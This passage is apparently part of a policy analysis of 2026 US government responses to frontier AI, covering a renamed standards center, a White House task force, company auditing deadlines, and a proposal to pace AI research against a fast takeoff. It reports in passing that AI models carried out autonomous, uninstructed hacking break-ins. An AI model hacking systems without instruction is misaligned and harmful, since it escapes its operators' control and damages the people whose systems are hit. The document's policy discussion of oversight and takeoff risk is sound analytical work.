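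The center took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as part of this change. Its mandate hardly changed. NIST's page on the center lists the six tasks that the U.S. Department of Commerce gave it in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The center is still supposed to focus on "demonstrable risks", and system autonomy is still missing from the examples. Someone appears to have replaced that one term without reconsidering the rest of the text, since the page still refers to the Department of Defense, which Trump's orders have called the Department of War since September 2025.

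After July, nobody could reasonably deny that autonomous hacking by American models was a demonstrable risk. If Lutnick's staff had left system autonomy out in 2025 only because they doubted it was realistic, the break-ins gave them a good reason to put it back. Its absence from the mandate therefore makes it a little more likely that the original omission had to do with the term's political associations. But the mandate's omission could equally be a result of inattention, since the page was probably a low priority that autumn.

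The center's place in the government also became less clear, because it formally remained part of NIST but reported informally to the White House as well. This may give its findings a better chance of reaching decision-makers, which they seldom did in June, but the arrangement can end as soon as those decision-makers lose interest.

### The task force and the December deadlines

Trump announced Jay Clayton's "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, CBS News reported. The group adopted its charter by October 15, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On December 3 its leaders met the six companies that had signed the accord and agreed on dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

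- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance.

The commitments are specific enough for outsiders to check whether a company has kept them, but they are less demanding than they sound. Each company hires its own auditor, and Stan notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The standards are also internal, so two companies could meet the January deadline with very different controls.

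The White House's statement also addressed recent discoveries by AI companies about the security of cryptography, which protects data sent over the internet. The task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that these discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

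The meeting took place a month after the midterms. If Trump had wanted the accord only as an election promise, his officials would have had little reason to return to it and set dates. The timing makes the electoral explanation less likely, but a broader concern with public opinion may still have played a part, since voters will still be worried about AI in 2027.

### Which beliefs the year's decisions reflect

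Several changes in outlook could have led Trump's officials to expand testing. They would not all have led to the same kind of testing.

| Change in outlook | Policy one would expect | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is better at hacking than officials thought | Hacking tests and help for defenders | Trump ordered both in June |
| AI is more likely to act without instructions | Monitoring of models during training | Companies promised this in September, but the center's mandate stayed the same |
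| A fast takeoff is more likely | Tests of AI's ability to do AI research, and government review before a company uses a model internally | The June order and the center's mandate contain neither |
| No new belief, but more public pressure | Visible promises before the election | The September accord fits well, the June order poorly |

The case for the first row is strong. The response to Mythos began within weeks, the officials involved talked about software flaws and banks, and the order's central label depends only on hacking. The June order was also poorly suited to winning votes, because Trump signed it in private, its tests are classified, and the framework that followed is secret.

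Officials were already concerned about hacking before Mythos. Lutnick's 2025 mandate put cybersecurity first, and in May of that year Vice President JD Vance worried about AI's effect on the security of bank accounts. Mythos probably changed their estimate of how soon the danger would arrive and how large it would be. They still disliked regulation, as the cancelled signing shows. In the background section's terms, officials now expected more benefit from safeguards but still saw large drawbacks in them, so they adopted a policy with a low burden.

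Evidence for the second row is weaker. The accord's wording about unintended hacking clearly responds to the summer's incidents. Without the break-ins, the companies would have been less likely to promise such controls, and Trump less likely to ask for them. But the government took on no new task. Officials may have concluded that the companies could handle the problem, or they may have wanted to be seen responding with little effort.

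These decisions barely address takeoff. A takeoff would begin inside a company, where researchers can use a model for months before anyone else sees it, so a review that starts 30 days before the model goes to trusted partners could come too late. The accord covers training, but it leaves monitoring to the companies and names hacking and weapons as the risks, not AI research. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic appeared in November, after all of these decisions except the December deadlines, which added detail to promises made in September.

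None of this shows that officials thought a takeoff unlikely. An official who became convinced in April that one was coming might still have focused on hacking first, because it was the danger everyone involved could agree on. The classified tests may also cover more than the order requires.

A change of personnel could explain some of the shift, even if no one changed their mind. In March, weeks before Mythos appeared, Sacks, the official most openly doubtful of takeoff, announced that he was leaving his post as AI adviser. Bessent and Wiles, who favored some oversight, then took leading roles. If Sacks had stayed, he might have stopped the order or weakened it further. But he remained influential, and in June Ryan Baasch, a deputy director of the National Economic Council, was still pressing for terms closer to Sacks's views. Bessent's behavior is also hard to explain by Sacks's absence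 alone, since it was Mythos that gave him a reason to summon bank executives.

Public anxiety probably mattered more in September than in June. The Reuters/Ipsos poll and the approaching election help explain why Trump wanted a public ceremony with chief executives, and the industry's donations to his allies may help explain why he didn't ask for anything compulsory. These factors explain much less about the NSA's classified testing program.

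### Amodei's plan to pace AI research

In November, Amodei addressed takeoff directly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which called for laws requiring frontier developers to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block dangerous training runs. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause.

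The wait would have little effect on slow progress but would greatly slow a takeoff. In the background section's example of a takeoff, each generation of AI takes half as long as the one before, starting at 12 months. With a wait of 75 days (about two and a half months) between generations, the second would take eight and a half months instead of six, and the tenth would take about two and a half months instead of less than a day. Ten generations would take almost four years, and every later one would add at least two and a half months. Research could still become very fast, but people would always have some time to examine a model before its successor arrived.

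Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that companies were seeking rules that would protect them from competition. The suspicion has some basis, because Anthropic can afford outside testing and embedded evaluators more easily than a new company can. The waiting period is a poor example, however, because it would apply to developers with much stronger models than before. It would burden whichever company was ahead the most, since a rival three months behind could use the time to catch up.

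The objection, an accusation of regulatory capture, also differs from Sacks's August 2025 argument that the rapid takeoff people feared had not happened. If he still thought so, he could have replied that a waiting period between generations solves a problem that does not exist. Whether the accusation is fair does not depend on the speed of progress, so it does not show whether he had revised his forecast.
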